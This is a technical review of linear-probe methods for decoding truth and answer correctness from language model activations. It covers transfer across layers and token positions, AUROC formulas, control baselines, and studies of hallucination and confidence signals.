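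Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*, found a code that changes over time in a speech network. The network had learned from 6,000 hours of unlabeled audiobooks to predict the next 120 ms of sound. It produces a vector of 512 numbers every 10 ms, and the researchers trained a decoder at each of 160 steps to identify a speech sound. The sounds lasted 84 ms on average but were decodable for 540 ms.

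For the transfer test, Liu and colleagues set a threshold of 40% accuracy, where always choosing the most common sound would give 11%. Sounds could be decoded above this threshold for more than 200 ms on average, but no single decoder stayed above it for longer than 100 ms. The matrices resembled those in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, which came from MEG recordings of people listening to speech. Acoustic features computed directly from the audio did not show the pattern, so the network must have acquired it in training. Apparently, a network can develop a changing code just by learning to predict, without any knowledge of words.

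### How activations differ from brain recordings

*An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG* (Carlson, Grootswagers and Robinson, 2019) explains that EEG and MEG also pick up muscle activity, eye movements and interference from the surroundings. Two trials with the same picture therefore give different readings. A language model produces the same activations each time it reads the same text, apart from rounding differences, so the "noise" in a truth probe's data is variation between items. True statements differ because they name different cities and countries, some famous and others obscure. Only more, and more varied, statements help, because running the same ones again adds nothing.

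This variation changes from site to site. At "Canada", much of it reflects which country the token names. At the colon, the token is the same in every prompt, so all the variation comes through attention. Neuroscientists can infer a changed code from failed transfer only if the noise is stable over time, an assumption that *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* states explicitly. There is good reason to expect that the noise in a language model is not stable.

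Linear probes suit transformers better than brains in one respect. The next layer of a transformer receives exactly the vector that the probe reads, although it might not use the same direction as the probe. A single EEG channel mixes the activity of thousands of neurons from different regions, and Carlson and colleagues consider it implausible that any one neuron could read all the activity on the cortical surface.

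The residual stream also makes transfer across layers easy to obtain, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. If Δ is the difference between the average true and the average false activation in one layer, and Δ′ the same difference in a higher layer, then:

w · Δ′ = w · Δ + w · Δ_added

If the later layers add nothing related to truth along w, the last term is zero and the two averages stay equally far apart along w. A square block across layers may therefore show only that one layer wrote the information and no later layer overwrote it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly notes that analysing each layer separately tends to find several copies of one computation. A remedy is to probe what each component adds as well as the running sum. *Beyond Linear Decodability* includes both kinds of site.

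There is no such default between positions. Suppose a probe trained at "Canada" in layer 15 works at the colon in layer 20. Either attention has copied the information into the same direction, or the model has computed the statement's truth again from stored information about Chicago and Canada and written the result in that direction. The transfer score alone can't distinguish these cases. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because attention applies a linear transformation to what it copies, which can change its direction.

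The order of computation rules out some explanations for transfer. If the probe trained at "Canada" in layer 15 also works at the colon in layer 12, the information at the colon must come from a lower layer or from a separate computation. A probe trained at the colon can also work at "Canada", even though no information flows in that direction, because the matrix shows whether activations encode information similarly, not how information moves between them.

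The positions before the deciding word provide a control that brain experiments rarely have. Suppose the dataset contains each city twice, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. The two versions have identical activations up to the word "in", so if both are in the test set, the AUROC at those positions must be exactly 0.5. Any other value means there is a mistake in the data or the code.

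This control works only for prepared statements. In text that the model writes itself, the activation before a word helps determine which word comes next. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in such text. The probes were less accurate for more distant tokens, and eight tokens ahead they were no longer clearly better than guessing from word frequencies. Correctness may therefore be decodable shortly before the answer appears. In the speech network, sounds were likewise decodable from 180 ms before they began, partly because neighbouring sounds blend and partly because the network predicts them.

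### What a transfer score measures

Under fairly mild assumptions, the AUROC of a transferred probe follows from three things: the probe's weights w, the difference Δ′ between the two class averages at the test site, and the covariance Σ′ there, which describes how activations vary within a class. Draw one true and one false statement at random and subtract the false one's score from the true one's. The result has:

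mean = w · Δ′

variance = wᵀΣ′w + wᵀΣ′w = 2 wᵀΣ′w

The two variances add because the statements are independent draws. The AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, this chance is:

AUROC = Φ( w · Δ′ / √(2 wᵀΣ′w) )

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove this textbook result in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ′ is their average. The scores need to be normally distributed, but the activations don't. Ying and colleagues found that the scores were roughly normal for most probes and datasets they checked.

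The training site enters the formula only through w. The highest value that any linear probe can reach depends only on the test site. For classes with a shared covariance, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives it as:

best AUROC = Φ( J / √2 ), where J = √(Δ′ᵀ Σ′⁻¹ Δ′)

The diagonal cell in each column shows how well a probe performs when it is trained and tested at the same site, so it is the right baseline for the other cells in that column.

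The formula becomes simpler if the noise is equal in all directions. Let d be the distance between the class averages in standard deviations of the noise, and θ the angle between w and Δ′. Then:

AUROC = Φ( d × cos θ / √2 )

| Separation d | θ = 0° | θ = 60° | θ = 80° | θ = 90° | θ = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
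| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At a separation of 10, the AUROC is still 0.89 at an angle of 80°, although the probe captures only 17% of the distance between the classes. Good transfer therefore doesn't prove that two sites have the same truth direction. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* cautiously treats transfer in EEG as a sign that two patterns are "partially similar". Angles above 90° push the AUROC below 0.5, but a new probe fitted at the same site might still succeed.

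The AUROC on the diagonal barely reveals this problem, because it is practically 1 whether the separation is 5 or 10. Ying and colleagues report separations J between 22 and 2,725 in three language models. These values are probably far too high, because Ying and colleagues computed them on the same examples they used to find the best direction, and one dataset had only 371 examples for activations with 8,192 components. A held-out AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a separation of only about 3.3.

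Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured good transfer between clearly different directions. The study trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later models developed from each. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but on the main test set the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos also converted each AUROC back into a separation:

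separation along w = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

The share of the separation that survives is the transferred probe's separation divided by that of a probe trained on the later model. With equal noise, this share should equal cos θ. For example, if a site's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and a transferred one 0.80, the share is 0.51, which corresponds to an angle of about 59°. In the four models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, the share was 0.88 to 0.98, while cos θ was 0.82 to 0.86. The probes kept somewhat more of the separation than expected from the angle, though the uncertainty was large. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

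When the noise differs between components, the angle can understate or overstate how much a probe's misalignment hurts its performance. Suppose the class means differ by 3 in one component, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and are equal in a second. A probe that uses only the first component has an AUROC of 0.98. If the second component's noise has a standard deviation of 10, a probe with weights (1, 0.3) is only 17° away from that probe, but its AUROC is 0.75. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a probe with weights (1, 3) is 72° away and still has an AUROC of 0.98.

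Real activations are closer to this example than to the equal-noise case. In the data of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine between two probes by the covariance of the test data:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √( uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv )

Here u is the transferred probe, v is a probe trained on the test data, and Σ is the covariance of the test data with both classes pooled. Across ten truthfulness datasets in one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine. The fit was worse for difference-in-means probes (79%). These tests moved probes between datasets at one layer, but the formula applies in the same way to probes moved between sites.

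The AUROC can also fall without rotation. If the averages stay 3 apart along w but the noise along w doubles, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, the same as for a 60° rotation. This could easily happen across layers as the model adds unrelated information to the residual stream. Reporting w · Δ′ and wᵀΣ′w separately would distinguish the two cases.

### Splits, scaling and alignment

All versions of an item should be in the same part of the data. If "Chicago is in the United States" is in the training set and "Chicago is in Canada" is in the test set, a probe can memorize that Chicago goes with "true" and then misjudge the second statement. At positions before the country, where the two versions have identical activations, this could push the AUROC below 0.5, which could be mistaken for a reversed code. Paraphrases with the same label would instead inflate the score if they were divided between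 the training and test sets. The split must also be the same at all sites, since a city's name can remain readable in many layers and at many later tokens.

Tsatsos applied the same principle to prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training data.

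Each site also needs centring and scaling, which means subtracting each component's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training items. A few components of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a comparison. In one of Tsatsos's models, the cosine between unscaled directions varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. After scaling, it was stable at about 0.82. Scaling also matters for fitting, because logistic regression usually penalizes large weights and would otherwise underuse components with small values.

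Centring doesn't affect the AUROC, but scaling can, because dividing by the test site's standard deviations instead of the training site's changes the probe's direction in the original activation space. The strict test of an unchanged probe keeps the centring and scaling constants from the training site, as Tsatsos did. A study should report which version it used.

The method needs to compare tokens that have the same role in the template, such as the last token of the city, the last token of the country or the full stop. Many city names consist of several tokens, so the seventh token can be the country in one statement and "in" or part of the city's name in another. Averaging over these different roles blurs the matrix, as jitter does in brain data. Giulianelli and colleagues aligned positions by selecting sentences in which the subject, the distracting noun and the verb were always the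 same number of words apart.

### Shuffled labels and cluster tests

A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 training statements perfectly, even a random one. A simple check is to shuffle the labels, train again and see whether the held-out score falls to chance. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports such a check for probes that distinguish short-term from long-term preferences. The real probe reached 99.2% accuracy in its best layer, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% in every layer. The check can expose leaks between training and test data, but it can't rule out that the probe relies on wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between the wording and the label.

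The size of the matrix creates another problem. If no probe worked anywhere and each of the 147,456 cells had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 7,400 cells would still appear significant. Neuroscientists address this with cluster-based permutation tests. They mark all cells above a threshold, join neighbouring ones into clusters and add up the test statistics in each cluster. Then they randomize the data many times, repeat the procedure and record the largest cluster sum each time. A cluster in the real data counts as significant if its sum is larger than, for example, 95% of these. *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli* used 5,000 randomizations, swapping the condition labels within each participant. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)* (Fahrenfort, van Driel and colleagues, 2018) describes one toolbox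 that can compute temporal generalization matrices and correct for multiple comparisons.

A language model study has no participants, so the researcher has to swap labels within items, for example between the two Chicago statements. The test's result then applies to new statements but not to other models. With 1,000 randomizations and five data splits, the full test requires 1.92 million probes, which is a practical reason to use difference in means. It also isn't obvious which sites count as neighbours. Adjacent layers have similar activations because of the residual stream, but "Canada" and the full stop are adjacent tokens with different roles.

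Even a significant cluster doesn't show where transfer begins. *Auditory and Semantic Processing of Speech‐in‐Noise in Autism* notes that these tests can't reliably estimate when an effect occurs, and *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations* says the same about its duration and location. A cluster covering layers 13 to 25 is therefore evidence of transfer in that region, but not evidence that transfer begins at layer 13.

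### A baseline that uses only the wording

A probe may succeed because true and false statements contain different words or letter sequences. To measure how well these differences predict truth without a language model, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the frequencies of single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. Garg used the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark and compared the results with the accuracies they published for difference-in-means probes.

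When the training and test statements came from the same dataset, wording did little to help the text classifier tell true statements from false ones on most topics. Its accuracy was 46% for statements about cities, where chance is 50%, and 65% for Spanish–English translations. But it reached 99% for statements that one number is larger than another and 97% for statements that one number is smaller. High probe accuracy within either of these number-comparison datasets is therefore very weak evidence of a truth direction.

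The results for transfer between datasets were more varied:

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

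The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes read more than wording. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves:

share = (probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

In the last row, the 13B model's probe gets 93% of the statements wrong, and the text classifier gets all of them wrong. Number words that indicate a true "larger than" statement indicate a false "smaller than" one, so wording alone can account for the reversal, without the model representing truth in reverse for "smaller than". The 70B model's probe scores 0.55, which is much better than the text classifier but close to chance.

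The low score for negated cities has a different cause. Every negated statement repeats a city-country pair from the original dataset with the opposite label, and the text classifier had memorized some of these pairs. A linear text classifier scored 0.47, close to chance, so the 70B probe's score of 0.37 is harder to attribute to wording than the 13B probe's 0.07 in the last row.

A probe's advantage over a classifier that uses only the text also depends on the test set. Tsatsos's probes for detecting harmful requests beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts designed so that both harmful and harmless requests contained alarming words. On an independent set of prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20.

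Tests of whether a probe transfers between sites need a text-only baseline even when the dataset stays the same. A probe trained at "Canada" may detect a word that happens to predict the label, and it will still work at the colon if attention has carried information about that word there. The baseline should use only the text up to the position that the probe reads. For a probe at "in", that text is "The city of Chicago is in", and for a probe at the colon, it is the whole prompt.

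## Where the correctness of a generated answer can be decoded

A model's free-text response may surround the answer with many other words, so researchers who want to predict whether the answer is correct have to choose which tokens to probe. Orgad and colleagues (2024, later published at ICLR 2025) compared the options by training a separate probe at each layer and token position, from the end of the question to the end of the response.

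The study covers Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The ten datasets include trivia, film roles, maths problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Most have 10,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions. The researchers excluded refusals to answer.

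### Finding the exact answer tokens

Earlier studies mostly probed the last token of the response or the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens and the tokens just before and after them. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer tokens are those of "Hartford", several words before the last token.

Testing which tokens would change the correctness of an answer is impractical for thousands of responses, so the researchers used simpler methods to locate the answer in the text. If a question had a fixed set of possible answers, they used simple rules. For open questions, they searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct up to five times to copy out the short answer, and accepted only text that occurs in the response. They dropped questions for which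 this failed. In a separate check on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models could extract answers from its own responses in 95% to 99% of cases.

For open questions, this shortcut locates right answers by text matching and most wrong ones with a language model. If the two methods pick slightly different stretches of text, such as a surname versus a full name, a probe could learn that difference instead of correctness, even after failed extractions are dropped.

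### How the signal changes over the response

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, correctness was already fairly easy to decode right after the question. The signal weakened as the response began, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again near the end without returning to its peak. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all models and datasets. The best layers were usually in the middle or later part of the network, as they often are for statements in the input. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven of the datasets:

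| Dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Second-to-last token of response | Last token of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Maths problems | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pronouns (Winogrande) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
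| Search queries with a Wikipedia page | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The researchers chose the best layer for each position separately, so the numbers in one row can come from different layers.

Probing the answer instead of the question adds 0.20 for maths problems but only 0.01 for film reviews, probably because the model works out a maths problem while writing the response, so many errors occur after the question. For a film review, the prompt contains all the evidence and the answer is one of two labels.

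The pattern has exceptions. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a probe at the end of the question did better than one at the exact answer in the base version of Mistral-7B (0.88 against 0.84). Probes also didn't always beat the model's own output probabilities. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability the base model gave to any exact answer token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe. In the instruction-tuned version, the probe did better, 0.85 to 0.74.

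The dip in scores during generation must reflect what a linear probe can read at those tokens, not a loss of information from the text. The text only gets longer, so a perfect predictor with access to all of it so far could never get worse at later positions, because it could ignore whatever had been added.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence of the same early decline. The researchers used 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes at five positions, starting just before the first generated token. From the first position to the fifth, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.63 to 0.60 in Qwen2.5-7B. Only the decline in Pythia-1.4B remains significant after correcting for the number of models. Because positions were counted from the start of the response, the later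 ones mix answer tokens with other words. A score based on the probabilities of the generated tokens beat the best probe in the five largest models (0.75 versus 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B), but it isn't available until the model has generated the answer.

Answers often consist of several tokens, and studies disagree about which is best to probe. Orgad and colleagues got better results from the last exact answer token than from the first. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that the first token of a hallucinated passage carries a stronger signal than the later ones. The results may differ because Orgad and colleagues judged the whole answer, which is complete only at its last token, while the 2025 study tried to detect each hallucinated token separately. Later tokens of a wrong name may look normal because they follow naturally from the first.

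Disabling parts of a model also shows that it processes factual tokens differently from the words around them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) switched off the feed-forward parts of a block of neighbouring layers in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This made names, numbers and other factual tokens much less probable but had almost no effect on function words. Unusually large drops were more common for hallucinated tokens than for others. The result shows which tokens depend most on these layers, but the size of the drop isn't a measure of correctness.

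### Transfer from one task to another

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. For each test dataset, they picked the position and layer that worked best on it and trained probes at that site on the other nine datasets. They scored each probe by the larger of its AUROC and one minus its AUROC, which counts a reversed ranking as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but this method cannot produce a score below 0.5, so exceeding it is not in itself evidence of a general correctness signal.

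Orgad and colleagues then compared the transferred probes with a baseline that uses only the model's output scores for the exact answer tokens, and the probes rarely beat it. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and film roles, or pronoun resolution and inference between sentences. Some transfer from trivia to maths remained unexplained. They concluded that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding correctness. The tasks therefore don't necessarily share a truth direction, even though the signal changes in a similar way over the response in all of them.

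### What a signal before the answer can mean

When a model samples its answers, a probe at the end of the question can rank questions by the expected success rate, but not the answers to one question. This limits its AUROC. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A probe that separates the two groups of questions perfectly, tested on one sampled answer per question, has an AUROC of:

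0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The first term covers pairs in which the right answer belongs to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question. The second covers pairs from the same group, which the probe can't rank but a probe at the answer itself could.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) defines the target as the probability that a sampled answer is wrong. A label taken from the model's single most probable answer can be very far from this value. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over many wrong answers, each less probable than the right one, the label is "correct" although 90% of sampled answers are wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead trained their probes on the share of wrong answers among ten samples. On the reading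 comprehension dataset SQuAD, this raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 in Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 in Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of their five models.

Their best probe gives each prompt position a weight, takes the weighted average of the activations, and applies a single linear classifier to the result. It can show which positions are useful, but not whether they encode correctness differently. On average, the best method applied before generation had an AUROC about 4% lower on SQuAD and about 7% lower on HotpotQA than the best method applied after generation.

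Orgad and colleagues showed that the signal at the exact answer can help choose among answers to the same question, as well as rank questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that the probe at the exact answer rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three datasets they tested, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The gains were large where the model was usually wrong but sometimes right, and small where it was already mostly right. Finding out whether the model itself uses a question-based and an answer-based signal separately requires interventions.

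### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-in-means probe on TriviaQA, using only the last token of the question, and tested it on other subjects. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a text classifier to predict each model's success from an embedding of the question, a list of numbers produced by a separate OpenAI model. The ranges in the table cover all six models:

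| Test questions | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe in five of the six models, so a good probe score there is weak evidence that the probe detects anything about the model's own knowledge. The results on new subjects are better evidence, because the probe kept much more of its accuracy than the text classifier did. Probes did poorly on early layers, and their scores levelled off around the middle of the network.

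Part of this signal may reflect whether the model is about to decline to answer. Some models wrote "I don't know" despite the instruction to answer, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these responses as wrong. The questions that received these responses had the lowest probe scores, below those the models tried to answer and got wrong. The researchers suggest that the direction may represent confidence.

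Before a model answers a maths problem, a probe trained on such problems can predict whether it will succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes this way and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The near-chance results on word problems arose because the direction learned from trivia doesn't transfer to maths.

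Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the signal weakens when a model reasons for longer. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of problems it solved by majority vote rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense if more of what decides the outcome happens after the question. A small non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, and they infer that the information is still there but harder to read linearly. But the non-linear probe was much worse than the linear one at predicting the success rate, so this explanation is uncertain.

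A question-only probe can also succeed by learning which subjects are hard. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers most history questions incorrectly but answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly. A probe that has only learned to recognize history questions would wrongly predict that the model will fail on the Lincoln questions.

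*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured how much such cues contribute. Its 784 questions include obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, because with only easy old facts and recent events, a probe could succeed by recognizing recent dates. Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that used features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the classifier at predicting correctness, which is within the variation between test runs. On obscure facts alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate.

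On two other trivia datasets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-based classifiers by 21 to 25 points. When Kazei applied probes trained on one dataset to another, this model's probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference between models, since the advantage over the question-based classifiers was almost the same for Qwen3-4B as for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly, and that the reports on the other models describe no such stage. This could explain the result, but Kazei didn't test it.

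### Intermediate answers in reasoning text

Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied these answers in six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark the start of a new attempt, and used another language model to find and grade the answer in each part. They then trained a probe on the last layer at the last token of each part to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one was often good enough.

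Probe AUROCs were mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one 32B model on competition problems. In an 8B model, a probe trained on the MATH dataset reached 0.84 on MATH and 0.83 on GSM8K. Probes transferred less reliably between maths and logic. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for a probe trained on such puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on paragraphs before the intermediate answer, which reached 79% accuracy at best. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after 10% of the paragraphs, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the end. Correctness is partly predictable before the answer appears, but the early signal may reflect the problem's difficulty. The model has already read the question, and it may have written earlier answers to the same problem.

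Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define a quantity that connects the signals before and after the answer:

value at step t = probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the reasoning up to step t

At the end of the question, the probability that the final answer will be correct is the model's expected success rate on that question. This probability changes as the model writes, and it is 0 or 1 once the answer has appeared. If a researcher trains probes at several positions to predict whether the final answer is right, the probes share the same labels but estimate a different probability at each position.

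Subhnil and colleagues estimated these values for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems by having the models continue from many intermediate steps, usually 8 or 16 times per step. They distinguished problems that the model almost never solved, solutions that a single step made almost impossible to rescue, and wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every tested step. Their main probe, a small transformer that read the activations of two layers over the whole solution, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks or retracts its work, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B. Both differences were below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the activations.

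For the 8B model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had ruined, but to only 47% of those that the model could still have rescued. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on the success rates of the continuations, and it tended to rank the two groups in the opposite order. The probes also differed in several other ways, so the difference in training labels alone may not explain the reversal. No single probe located the step that ruined a solution more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length. A decodable signal of overall correctness therefore may not show where the reasoning went wrong.

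Orgad and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024 that are small by current standards. Newer studies extend parts of their map, and one of them, *Reasoning Theater* (2026), covers DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its probes, applied across layers and positions, predict which option the model will choose in a multiple-choice test, not whether that option is right. The final answer was decodable from about layer 20 to layer 60. On a general knowledge test, the probes did better than chance while the model was still reading the question. On harder science questions, the answer became decodable much more gradually during the reasoning. So in large models too, the answer to some questions, but not others, is largely determined before the reasoning starts.

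### The signal as a shift in class means

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what probes use to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of prepared answers, and read the activation at the last token. They write the difference between the two class averages as δ and call it the mean shift. The AUROCs are averages over all nine combinations of model and dataset:

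| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score along δ only | 0.834 |
| Linear classifier that also estimates the noise | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Classifier after removing δ from the activations | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues take the last row as confirmation that δ is necessary for detection. But removing δ gives the two classes the same average in every direction, so the AUROC of a linear probe should be about 0.5 whatever the data are about. A more informative result is that a small neural network, which could use other differences between the classes, scored within 0.002 of logistic regression.

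Logistic regression beats the score along δ because it can rely less on noisy components, whereas δ ignores how noisy they are.

In this setting, none of twelve more complicated probe designs beat logistic regression, and averaging probes from five layers raised the AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.954. Across 25 models, scores rose from 0.86–0.91 in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 in one with 70 billion.

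But a signal that is simple within one dataset may not generalize to others. The mean shifts of different datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues also applied the direction learned from prepared answers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answers that the model had generated itself. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, and the mean shifts in the two settings had a cosine of −0.095. A probe's high score on prepared answers therefore does little to predict how well it will detect a model's own errors.

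### Why separately trained probes can't identify a lasting signal

The AUROC of a fresh probe reflects how large the mean shift at its site is compared with the noise, but not where it points. The AUROCs of Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA could therefore come from very different internal signals. Take three components with equal noise of standard deviation 1, and consider three hypothetical cases:

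| Case | Mean shift at end of question | Mean shift at exact answer | Mean shift at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting signal | (1.00, 0, 0) | (1.47, 0, 0) | (0.78, 0, 0) |
| A second signal added at the answer | (1.00, 0, 0) | (1.00, 1.08, 0) | (0.78, 0, 0) |
| Three separate signals | (1.00, 0, 0) | (0, 1.47, 0) | (0, 0, 0.78) |

In every case, fresh probes have AUROCs of 0.76, 0.85 and 0.71, exactly as in the study. The cases differ only when the probe from the end of the question is tested, unchanged, at the other two positions:

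| Case | End of question | Exact answer | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting signal | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| A second signal added at the answer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Three separate signals | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the model might have a single estimate of confidence that becomes more accurate at the answer. In the second, an estimate based on the question persists, and the model adds information about the particular answer. In the third, each position encodes the information differently. The experiment with 30 sampled answers doesn't distinguish between these cases either, because the value along a single lasting direction could also change with the answer the model has written.

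## How the truth direction changes from layer to layer

Most truth-probe studies drew their conclusions from a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four models and compared the results. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But the early probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, so they had apparently learned something other than truth.

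### The layers where truth becomes decodable

The study uses six tasks about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic. Within each group, later tasks need more steps to check:

| Task | What has to be checked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
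| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and 70% are used for training. The wrong results in the arithmetic tasks are off by at most 10, so they aren't obviously wrong. The four models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 26 to 42 layers. The probes are logistic regressions applied to the residual stream at the final full stop.

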